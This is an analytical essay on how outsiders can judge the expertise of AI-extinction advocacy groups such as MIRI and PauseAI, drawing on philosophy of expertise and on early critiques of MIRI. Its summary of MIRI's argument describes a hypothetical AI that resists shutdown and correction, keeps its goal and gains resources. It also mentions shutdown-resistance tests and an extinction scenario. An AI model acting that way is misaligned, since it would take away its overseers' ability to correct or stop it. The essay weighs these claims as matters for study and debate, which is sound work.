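# The credibility and expertise of advocacy groups that warn about advanced AI

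## Which groups warn about advanced AI, and why is their standing disputed?

A few non-profit advocacy groups, most of them small, argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. They try to change public opinion and press governments to slow or stop AI development. They work outside universities and AI companies, though several also do research. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has given this warning for more than two decades. In September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in protest at the danger, members of Congress began to seek out MIRI's staff. Its president, Nate Soares, had planned to meet one representative but ended up answering questions from about six, according to an account by the journalist Matt Stieb quoted in the newsletter thezvi. *I am the Hoax Buster*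 (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax".

### The warning, step by step

The fullest version comes from MIRI's *The Problem*, which starts from the leading AI companies' stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) compares AGI with a typical human. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the groups and their funders, describes an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task and quotes OpenAI's own definition, which is based on economically valuable work. A system could meet the loosest of these definitions years before it met the strictest, so two people who agree about everything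 the machine can do could still disagree about whether a prediction of AGI has come true.

MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and expects it to follow AGI quickly. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the skull, and an AI that is good at AI research can help build a better one, which can then do the same. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself without limit. The precedent shows that AI can pass human level quickly, but not whether it would do so in science or politics,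 where feedback is slow and hard to get.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, described the same step to a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said that companies plan to automate AI research itself, and that people who now manage AI workers would come to resemble the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, dependent on AI-generated explanations of what was going on.

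Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near able to do this for a superintelligence. Engineers write the learning algorithm and choose the data, but they understand only a small part of how the resulting network works. MIRI argues that training rewards behaviour, and that many different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Developers could also choose a goal that turns out badly when a very capable system carries it to extremes, but MIRI worries less about this because it doubts that anyone can yet give a system a chosen goal at all.

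MIRI argues that people would lose control of an AI that was competent enough and had the wrong goal. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings, yet it never goes easy on an opponent and it replans around every obstacle. A far more capable system working towards almost any long-term goal would do better if it kept running, kept its goal unchanged and gained resources, so people who tried to switch it off or correct it would be obstacles too. Engineers ordinarily fix problems after something fails, but a bad enough failure here would leave nobody to fix it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments take no aggressive action soon. That figure is an overall judgement, and the document gives no calculation for it.

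Others in the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders and groups concerned above all with this risk, hold a milder view. Campos and Schiff trace it to the mid-2010s and to three people: Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the researcher Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems less intractable than MIRI did, so people could learn along the way. They still took the danger seriously enough to devote careers or fortunes to it. An objection to MIRI's 90% may therefore not weaken the case for the broader worry.

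### The groups and their neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. According to the chronology on MIRI's website, he saw the alignment problem within about three years; Campos and Schiff say the institute turned to countering the risk in 2005. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the following years on mathematical problems that its staff thought relevant to alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work would produce results in time. After ChatGPT brought the subject to a mass audience, they turned to the public, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research. One reader who admired the decision asked in the comments how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organisation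 could make a difference in policy.

MIRI now has a team that works on how governments could enforce a halt. In 2025 that team drafted an international agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, still describes MIRI as working on mathematical approaches to safety. MIRI's history makes it hard to portray its founders as people who simply dislike technology. But the group now asking for trust also gave up on its own research programme, and it acknowledges this, writing that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

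The Future of Life Institute has always relied on public events and famous people. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, co-founded it in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, signed by Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, among others. Its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026 featured both the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

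Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. The center does research but is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it. The statement was easy to sign in one respect, since it contains no probability, date or mechanism.

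ControlAI, which began in 2023, tries to persuade legislators one at a time. Its Canadian lead, who writes as Ishual, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) that he has personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers for at least half an hour each since July 2025. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, relies on volunteers and street protest. Holly Elmore founded its American branch. PauseAI openly relies on other people's authority to make its case to the public. Its *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* collects warnings from Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

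Two smaller groups produce material that the others use. Palisade Research tests how AI models behave, including whether they resist being switched off. In the autumn of 2026, it released interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about extinction risk. Thezvi noted that most of those interviewed were former employees, because current employees face pressure to stay quiet. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which he calls "a small research nonprofit". Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes, year by year, how superintelligence might arrive and lead to human extinction.

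Most of these groups have ties to two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that came out of Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI, and its members value explicit probabilities and a willingness to accept uncomfortable conclusions. Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Their movement, which took its name in 2011 among academics in Oxford, first focused on global poverty and later became a main source of funds for work on extinction risk. Journalists often merge the two communities. Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist, whereas Campos and Schiff describe him as the central figure of the rationalists and the effective altruists as newcomers who moved money and influence away from MIRI's outlook.

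Advocacy groups that warn about advanced AI are easily confused with university researchers, AI companies' safety teams and organisations that evaluate AI models. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts how university researchers made the same danger an academic subject. Their best-known centre was Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ safety teams while building the systems themselves. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, and their usefulness depends on all sides accepting their measurements. These kinds of organisation want different things from new laws. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) mentions a draft law from ControlAI and a draft treaty from MIRI as rival proposals for Congress, and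 separately raises the concern that some bills would bar METR and Apollo from becoming licensed evaluators.

People often cross these lines. Before he joined ControlAI, Ishual was a senior safety scientist in Bengio's research group. In the summer of 2026 an academic conference accepted six papers by MIRI's governance researchers. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) shows that its leaders were appearing on Fox News and at a CNBC summit for chief executives during the same period. There are also ties to industry. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's largest donor and became their first investor. DeepMind is now Google's main AI laboratory. A label such as "activist" or "independent researcher" therefore tells readers little about what a particular person knows.

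### Being believed and being heard

The representatives who crowded into Soares's meeting asked him, among other things, "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" Answering these questions takes different kinds of standing. The first requires a factual forecast, and its value depends on the forecaster's knowledge of AI, reasoning and track record. The second also involves values and interests, so a trade union or a parents' association has a claim to be heard on it, however little its members know about neural networks.

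Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the heads of AI companies untrustworthy and self-interested but advised taking them seriously when they say their technology is dangerous. In the same statement, which appears in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Greer said lawmakers should turn to independent experts, civil society and the communities that AI affects most for policy.

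A group's success at persuading politicians is weak evidence that its warnings are correct. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement on AI, but their support adds little to the case that superintelligence would be fatal, because few of them could have checked the argument for themselves. Conversely, a group might be right about the danger but have a poor idea of which law would reduce it.

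The response to a warning about AI depends a great deal on who gives it. A columnist recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that Yudkowsky had tried for years, with little success, to convey the urgency of the problem. Congress began to pay attention when a 27-year-old company insider said much the same. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, explained that most politicians had never before heard from a researcher. MIRI has employed researchers since its early years, so his remark suggests that politicians don't count them as researchers.

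Critics of these groups object to different things. AI ethics researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of hypothetical superintelligence distracts from current harms such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, so their dispute is largely about whose concerns get attention. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" dispute the forecast itself. They think AI is powerful but ordinary, and reject both utopian and apocalyptic predictions. Accelerationists, who want AI built faster and with few rules, also tend to attack the groups' motives. Trump's adviser David Sacks, for example, speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

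The remaining critics share the fear of advanced AI but want higher standards from those who voice it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) criticizes the movement for working behind closed doors for years among people who already agreed with one another. It cites a survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Campos and Schiff record a related criticism, more directly about expertise, that only a minority of the people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might fit real AI systems badly.

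## How can an outsider judge a group's expertise?

Most people cannot check whether MIRI's concepts fit real AI systems, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a novice in this position, who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none firm enough to judge the experts by, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well they see. For judging intellectual expertise, he lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

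Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". Experts in the strong sense hold many true beliefs about the main questions of their subject and have the skill to answer new ones. Experts in the weak sense know the evidence, the arguments and who holds which view. Someone who has read the literature on AI extinction for twenty years is an expert in the weak sense. Whether that person is also an expert in the strong sense depends largely on whether their main conclusions are true, which is what an outsider is trying to find out.

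### Following the arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Technical vocabulary often causes this, but a novice can also understand a statement and still be unable to check it. MIRI's case contains many statements of this kind. Anyone can follow the claim that many different inner goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, but whether training tends to produce the wrong ones is a question about networks that their own builders understand poorly. Similarly, in the comparison with evolution, a reader can confirm that people like sugar, but not that training an AI resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to hold.

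A novice can learn something from how the two sides argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He is warier of quickness and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have without knowing more. Advocacy staff and AI companies' lobbyists who present their case to a hundred legislators will get good at presenting it, whether or not it is right.

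This test also works only if the two sides answer each other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that set out the critics' position rigorously. Most of the criticism appears in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this complaint comes partly from one of the advocacy groups. A novice who compares the two sides' arguments may therefore learn only which side writes papers. The critics may have no good answer, or they may think the idea doesn't deserve one, just as astronomers seldom publish rebuttals of astrology.

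### Counting experts

Goldman objects to simply siding with the larger number of experts, because some of them may believe whatever another expert believes. If a guru has a thousand such followers, their agreement gives a novice no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone.

Endorsements are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose an outsider gives a warning a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and each endorser is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second independent endorsement triples them again to 9 to 9, or 50%, and ten independent endorsements in total raise the probability above 99.9%. But if all ten endorsers follow one source, their endorsements amount to a single judgement, and the probability should stay at 25%.

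Goldman proves the point by splitting the weight of two endorsements, from X and Y, into two factors:

P(X and Y endorse, if true) / P(X and Y endorse, if false) = [P(X endorses, if true) / P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses given that X does, if true) / P(Y endorses given that X does, if false)]

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the last bracket equal 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement supports X's claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been mistaken.

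Real communities fall somewhere between the guru's followers and ten strangers. If the first endorsement in the example triples the odds and each of the other nine multiplies them by only 1.2, belief ends at about 63%, compared with 25% for the guru's followers and 99.9% for the strangers. An outsider would struggle to tell whether 1.2 is the right number. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same intellectual area often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party.

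People can add independent support for a view even if they first heard it from someone else. According to Goldman, Y's agreement with X can add weight if Y runs a separate experiment, or if Y listens to X's reasons, looks hard for flaws that X missed, and is still convinced. So researchers who first heard about extinction risk from Yudkowsky may still add something if they would have noticed a serious mistake in his reasoning. Partial disagreement is a useful sign that they would have. Christiano, Amodei and Karnofsky accepted that the danger was serious but rejected MIRI's pessimism about it. Their agreement that the danger is serious is stronger evidence because they evidently didn't just copy MIRI's views, but it doesn't support MIRI's figure of 90%.

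An outsider should judge sceptics' opinions the same way. An AI researcher who dismisses the danger because colleagues do adds no more evidence than a loyal follower of MIRI who repeats its warnings. Goldman says that when opinion is divided, a novice should weigh how reliable and independent the people on each side are, and that a small group can outweigh a larger one. For example, he would not switch to creationism if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

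On this account, credentials are another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners are satisfied that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. An outsider can infer from a doctorate in machine learning that the holder can build and test neural networks, but no comparable degree exists for predicting what a superintelligence would do. MIRI's shortage of technical training therefore does more to weaken its claims about how networks learn than its claims about whether governments could enforce a halt.

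### Motives and past predictions

A group's interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. This doesn't show that any particular company study was wrong, but it gives a reader good reason to discount company-sponsored studies as a group. AI companies have an obvious interest in believing that their products are safe enough to build, while advocacy groups depend on donors who think the products may not be. Comparing interests therefore helps a reader choose between the two sides only if one side's interest is much stronger.

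Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, partly because it is harder for a novice to see. Such a bias also makes it hard for the novice to judge how much weight to give agreement among the field's experts. He mentions research communities that overstate their evidence to outsiders when competing for funds. A critic could say this of people who study extinction risk, and a defender could say it of people who promise that AI will cure diseases.

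Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In his example, only a specialist in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows their expertise even to people who know no astronomy.

Outsiders can never confirm a prediction that AI will kill everyone, because nobody would be left to give the forecasters credit. Until then, the forecasters can say that the time has not come, or that people listened and averted the disaster. Outsiders therefore have to look at smaller predictions, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year, or whether they would resist attempts to switch them off. Goldman warns that a correct prediction may be luck. Predicting whether AI will improve quickly is close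 to answering a yes-or-no question, so plenty of people will have guessed right. A correct forecast that picks one outcome from many possible ones is much stronger evidence of knowledge.

Goldman says that once some people have shown their expertise through results, a novice can also reasonably trust those they train or recommend. This is one reason Hinton matters so much to PauseAI and similar groups. He helped to invent neural networks, and anyone who uses a chatbot has seen that they work. That success makes him an authority on extinction only if forecasting AI's dangers belongs to the same field as building AI.

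### Which field is the relevant one?

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) argues that people must choose the relevant field before they can choose an expert within it. It also distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a science, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. Sociologists who study physicists usually reach only the interactional level. Many advocates probably reach the same level in machine learning, where they can follow a paper and question its authors but can't run the experiment.

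Formal qualifications do not settle who has contributory expertise. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills were contaminated by radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers had no scientific training, but Collins and Evans count them as experts because they knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the land. Official scientists were slow to listen to them. In Collins and Evans's view, scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism and should count as ordinary citizens there. By this standard, Hawking's warning about AI, which PauseAI displays, is a citizen's opinion, as a Nobel-winning chemist's dismissal of such warnings would be.

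Collins and Evans admit that they offer little help in choosing which field's experts to consult. Their rough test is whether a body of knowledge is continuous with that of the specialists already working on a problem. By this test, sheep farming is relevant to radiation ecology but astrology is not. A sceptic might compare people who study extinction from AI to the new sort of therapist in Collins and Evans's paper, who gains authority by creating a following. A defender would point out that much of alignment research consists of experiments on neural networks, which any machine-learning researcher can read and repeat. Collins and Evans argue that politicians have to decide before scientists have settled their disputes, so they cannot rely on the usual approach of waiting to see whose claims hold up.

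Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask, because skill at building AI does not bring knowledge of its dangers. Someone who knows everything about cement, he writes, does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. He says that a panel set up by the main scientific society for AI in 2009 was sceptical that AI would rapidly improve itself or escape human control on a large scale. He treats the panel's view as scepticism to be explained, and he lists the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried under "biased objections".

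Yampolskiy is right that expertise in one part of AI does not necessarily extend to the rest. A career image-recognition researcher may never have thought about how a much more capable system would respond to correction, and surveys suggest that many AI researchers are unfamiliar with basic safety concepts. But his rule leaves safety specialists to judge their own expertise. People mostly choose to study extinction risk because they already find it alarming. If only they may judge the risk, they will largely agree that it is real, whether or not it is, and by Goldman's formula such agreement adds almost no evidence. His appeal to the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" has this weakness.

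Every field attracts people who think its subject is important, and that belief alone is no reason to distrust them. Outsiders can judge cancer doctors by whether their patients recover, and fire engineers have real fires to learn from. Outsiders can also check some AI safety claims, such as those about how existing models behave in tests. They have no such check on claims about the probability of extinction, which need it most.

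It may be a mistake to look for a single field at all. Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the term "hybridized" for questions that need evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of AI extinction has at least as many parts:

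| Claim | People whose knowledge bears on it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach and then far exceed human ability | Machine-learning researchers, chip engineers, economists, forecasters | Dated predictions about what AI can do |
| Training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend | Machine-learning and alignment researchers | Tests on existing models, but not whether the results hold for superintelligence |
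| A system with the wrong goals would resist correction | Alignment researchers, decision theorists, computer security specialists | Experiments in which models face shutdown, with the same limit |
| People could not stop it | Security specialists, military strategists, biologists | Very little in advance |

Hardly anyone has expertise in all four rows, so nearly everyone with a confident opinion on the final answer is judging matters outside their own competence, which Ballantyne calls trespassing. His example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne objects to confident conclusions from people who lack the evidence or skills to reach them, not to people investigating other fields.

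Trespassers can claim in their defence that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks each defence works only rarely. People who dismiss alignment research as pseudoscience are using the first defence. That can be a fair judgement, as with astrology, but calling a field worthless is much easier than reliably recognising that it is. People who think MIRI's argument settles the matter have to explain why well-informed people still reject it.

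Skills can carry over to similar tasks. In one psychology experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But skills often don't carry over when the situation changes more than that. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne advises asking for a track record in the new field. Being a gifted programmer doesn't show that someone can predict how governments will behave, and a philosopher who reasons well about rational agents may be wrong about neural networks.

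His remedy is to learn the other field, work with people from it, or lower one's confidence. Lowering confidence would moderate the most confident estimates on both sides, but it would not remove the reason for concern. An advocate who cut their estimate of the chance of extinction from 90% to 20% would still be describing what most people would consider an emergency, and a sceptic who had put the chance near zero would have to raise it.

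Other writers find Ballantyne too strict. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* takes him to be telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to draw the lanes. That matters here because both AI builders and safety specialists could gain by claiming the whole subject for themselves. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they also require trespassers to know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. A group gives some evidence of this when it describes its critics' best arguments accurately and changes its claims after specialists find mistakes.

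### Experts without credentials

People with no relevant degree have won recognition as experts before. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied American AIDS activists who set out in the 1980s to change how researchers tested new drugs. One of them, Mark Harrington, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman remembered that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later called Harrington "a very sophisticated important contributor". By the time Epstein wrote, activists were full voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

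Epstein identifies four tactics behind this success. The activists learned the language of medical science and established themselves as the voice of patients. They combined moral and scientific arguments, arguing that trials that admitted women, minorities and drug users would be fairer and would give results that applied to everyone who needed the drug. They also took sides in existing disputes among researchers, notably over whether trials should use uniform groups of patients or reflect the messier conditions of ordinary medical practice.

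Advocacy groups that warn about AI can copy some of this by learning the technical language and taking sides in an existing dispute, since Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings from inside the field. When an academic conference accepted MIRI's papers on governance in 2026, the group gained a little of the recognition that Harrington had won, though for its policy research, not its forecast of extinction.

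The comparison between AIDS activists and AI advocacy groups fails in several places. Researchers needed the activists because no trial could succeed unless patients enrolled and followed the rules, whereas AI companies can train models without PauseAI's cooperation. The activists also knew, as researchers did not, that some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other drugs, so data that looked clean often weren't. Like the Cumbrian farmers, these patients were experts on their own situation, and nobody has that kind of first-hand experience of superintelligence. Epstein also notes that medicine is more open to outsiders than other sciences.

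Everyone in the AIDS dispute agreed that people were dying. Activists and researchers both wanted the experiments to go ahead but disagreed about how to run them, and the results would show which drugs worked. MIRI and PauseAI, by contrast, want AI companies to stop much of what they are doing, so a company researcher has a motive to deny that the groups have expertise. An outsider can therefore learn less from such a denial than from Richman's praise.

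As the activists learned to think like researchers, some came to favour the strict trials they had once attacked, and other activists accused them of losing touch with the patients they spoke for. Similarly, an advocacy group whose staff trained at AI companies and published with their researchers would be more credible on how models work, but its agreement with those researchers would carry less weight as an independent judgement.

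## What did early examinations of MIRI find?

When MIRI was mainly a research organisation, several outsiders assessed its expertise and published their reasoning. Most were deciding whether to fund it or advising potential funders. They used many of the tests that Goldman lists, following MIRI's arguments, looking for endorsements, counting its publications and paying specialists to read its papers. Their findings are more relevant to MIRI's competence at research than to whether AI will kill everyone.

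### Karnofsky's 2012 review

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with measurable results, in areas such as international aid, but its readers kept asking about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky had already written on GiveWell's blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. In 2012 he posted a long assessment of MIRI on LessWrong, where its supporters would see it. He advised against donating and thought that withholding money would probably help MIRI's mission more than donating would.

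MIRI's plan at the time was to work out, before anyone built a superintelligence, how to give one a "Friendly" goal, meaning one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this safely. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a team's formal argument that its AI was Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still publish security proofs that are wrong or prove the wrong thing.

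Karnofsky also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent works out which action scores highest and then carries it out. He expected AGI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software did, and he thought a tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. He complained that MIRI's publications assumed AGI would be an agent.

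His third objection was that the world would change so much before AGI arrived that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He estimated a more than 90% chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

These objections were mostly to MIRI's remedy. The first, if correct, makes superintelligence more frightening. Karnofsky mentioned other doubts, such as whether AGI was coming soon or would be as powerful as MIRI believed, but wrote that he would have found the case for MIRI strong if those had been his only doubts.

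The rest of the review dealt with MIRI as an organisation. Karnofsky thought that if MIRI had argued such enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either endorsing MIRI's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed. He had heard of a more relevant endorsement the previous year, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Jaan Tallinn, who would be MIRI's third-largest donor by 2014, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. But MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, later acknowledged that it was not really correct to say Google had an AGI team. Looks did understand AI, but by 2014 he was on MIRI's own list of research advisers.

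Karnofsky also criticised MIRI for avoiding regular feedback on whether its work was succeeding. It could have sought feedback by inventing something commercially useful, for example. This mattered more because MIRI's staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. When he asked for evidence of this, they referred him to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He had read and enjoyed most of them, but he compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He worried that MIRI's confidence in its own reasoning made it less willing to learn. When outsiders rejected its arguments, its staff often seemed to conclude that the outsiders were less rational, instead of checking the arguments again.

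MIRI's activities didn't seem to match its goals either. It published little for its size, and its core staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. Karnofsky's (2011) notes from an interview with its staff mention a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from MIRI, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and Karnofsky found no satisfactory public explanation.

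### What MIRI conceded

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with many of the criticisms, especially those of MIRI's past management. In his full reply he accepted that MIRI's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which he said it had not tried very hard to get. He thought MIRI's staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated how rational they were, himself included. Two former employees had committed the theft. MIRI had since won court judgments ordering them to repay everything, and had recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts regularly.

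Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He said that many of his improvements came from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit, and that when he phoned MIRI's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had failed too. One LessWrong reader asked how likely it was that MIRI was also ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers, if it had ignored the basic books on a subject where real expertise existed.

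The reader's question is reasonable, but the two subjects differ, because charity managers can consult a large body of tested advice and no such advice existed on superintelligence. Still, MIRI's failure to ask advisers for help suggests a habit of relying on its own reasoning, and a group that argues from first principles about an untested technology needs outside criticism more than a well-run charity does. Muehlhauser's candour is evidence in MIRI's favour, because a group convinced of its own superiority would have had trouble writing that reply. Some supporters also took the review seriously. In the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader who had often heard on the forum that donating to MIRI was a good idea found the review very persuasive, while another thought regulars already knew most of the criticisms.

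MIRI conceded little on the technical objections. Yudkowsky argued that a tool and an agent would need much the same machinery, including a model of the world and some way to identify what the user wants, so making either safe would take the same specialists. Muehlhauser added that companies would have strong reasons to build agents, which are more powerful, and that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. He also questioned whether MIRI could have foreseen Karnofsky's objection, because many people thought they had the one obvious solution, and Karnofsky's was not the one that leading AI researchers of earlier generations had proposed.

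### The argument over publications

In 2014 the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", alluding to Yudkowsky's popular online Harry Potter novel. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years before, disagreed and reprinted much of the exchange in *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

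Alexander defended MIRI by arguing that it had made a strange idea respectable. Hawking and Musk were talking about AI risk, and *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom that drew partly on MIRI's ideas, was a bestseller. su3su2u1 replied that this was publicity, which can attract money to nonsense. BlackLight Power, a company whose founder claimed to extract energy from water in a way that su3su2u1 considered crackpot physics, had raised nearly $100 million with backing from prominent energy investors.

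He then counted MIRI's publications and found 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its whole existence. He said most physics PhD graduates publish that many on their own in about half the time. His own most-cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed papers combined. He argued that if MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, an outsider should check whether they were using those ideas in their own work, which citations record directly. He valued citations for this reason rather than for prestige, and he thought famous supporters were useful only if they led researchers to use MIRI's ideas.

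Alexander and two others, one of whom worked at MIRI, offered several answers, including that MIRI had mainly been trying to raise awareness until about 2013, so its critics were judging it by the wrong standard. This is partly right. MIRI's website in 2008 listed education and outreach alongside research, and its ideas had reached at least some leading AI researchers. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, spent three pages on the possibility that AI's success might end the human race and cited Yudkowsky, and Russell was due to attend a MIRI workshop. Citation counts barely measure that kind of influence. But su3su2u1 remembered talks from before 2013 in which MIRI's speakers described research on friendly AI as their main purpose and said they were uniquely able to do it. MIRI's outreach could explain why it had published few papers, but it isn't evidence of exceptional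 research ability.

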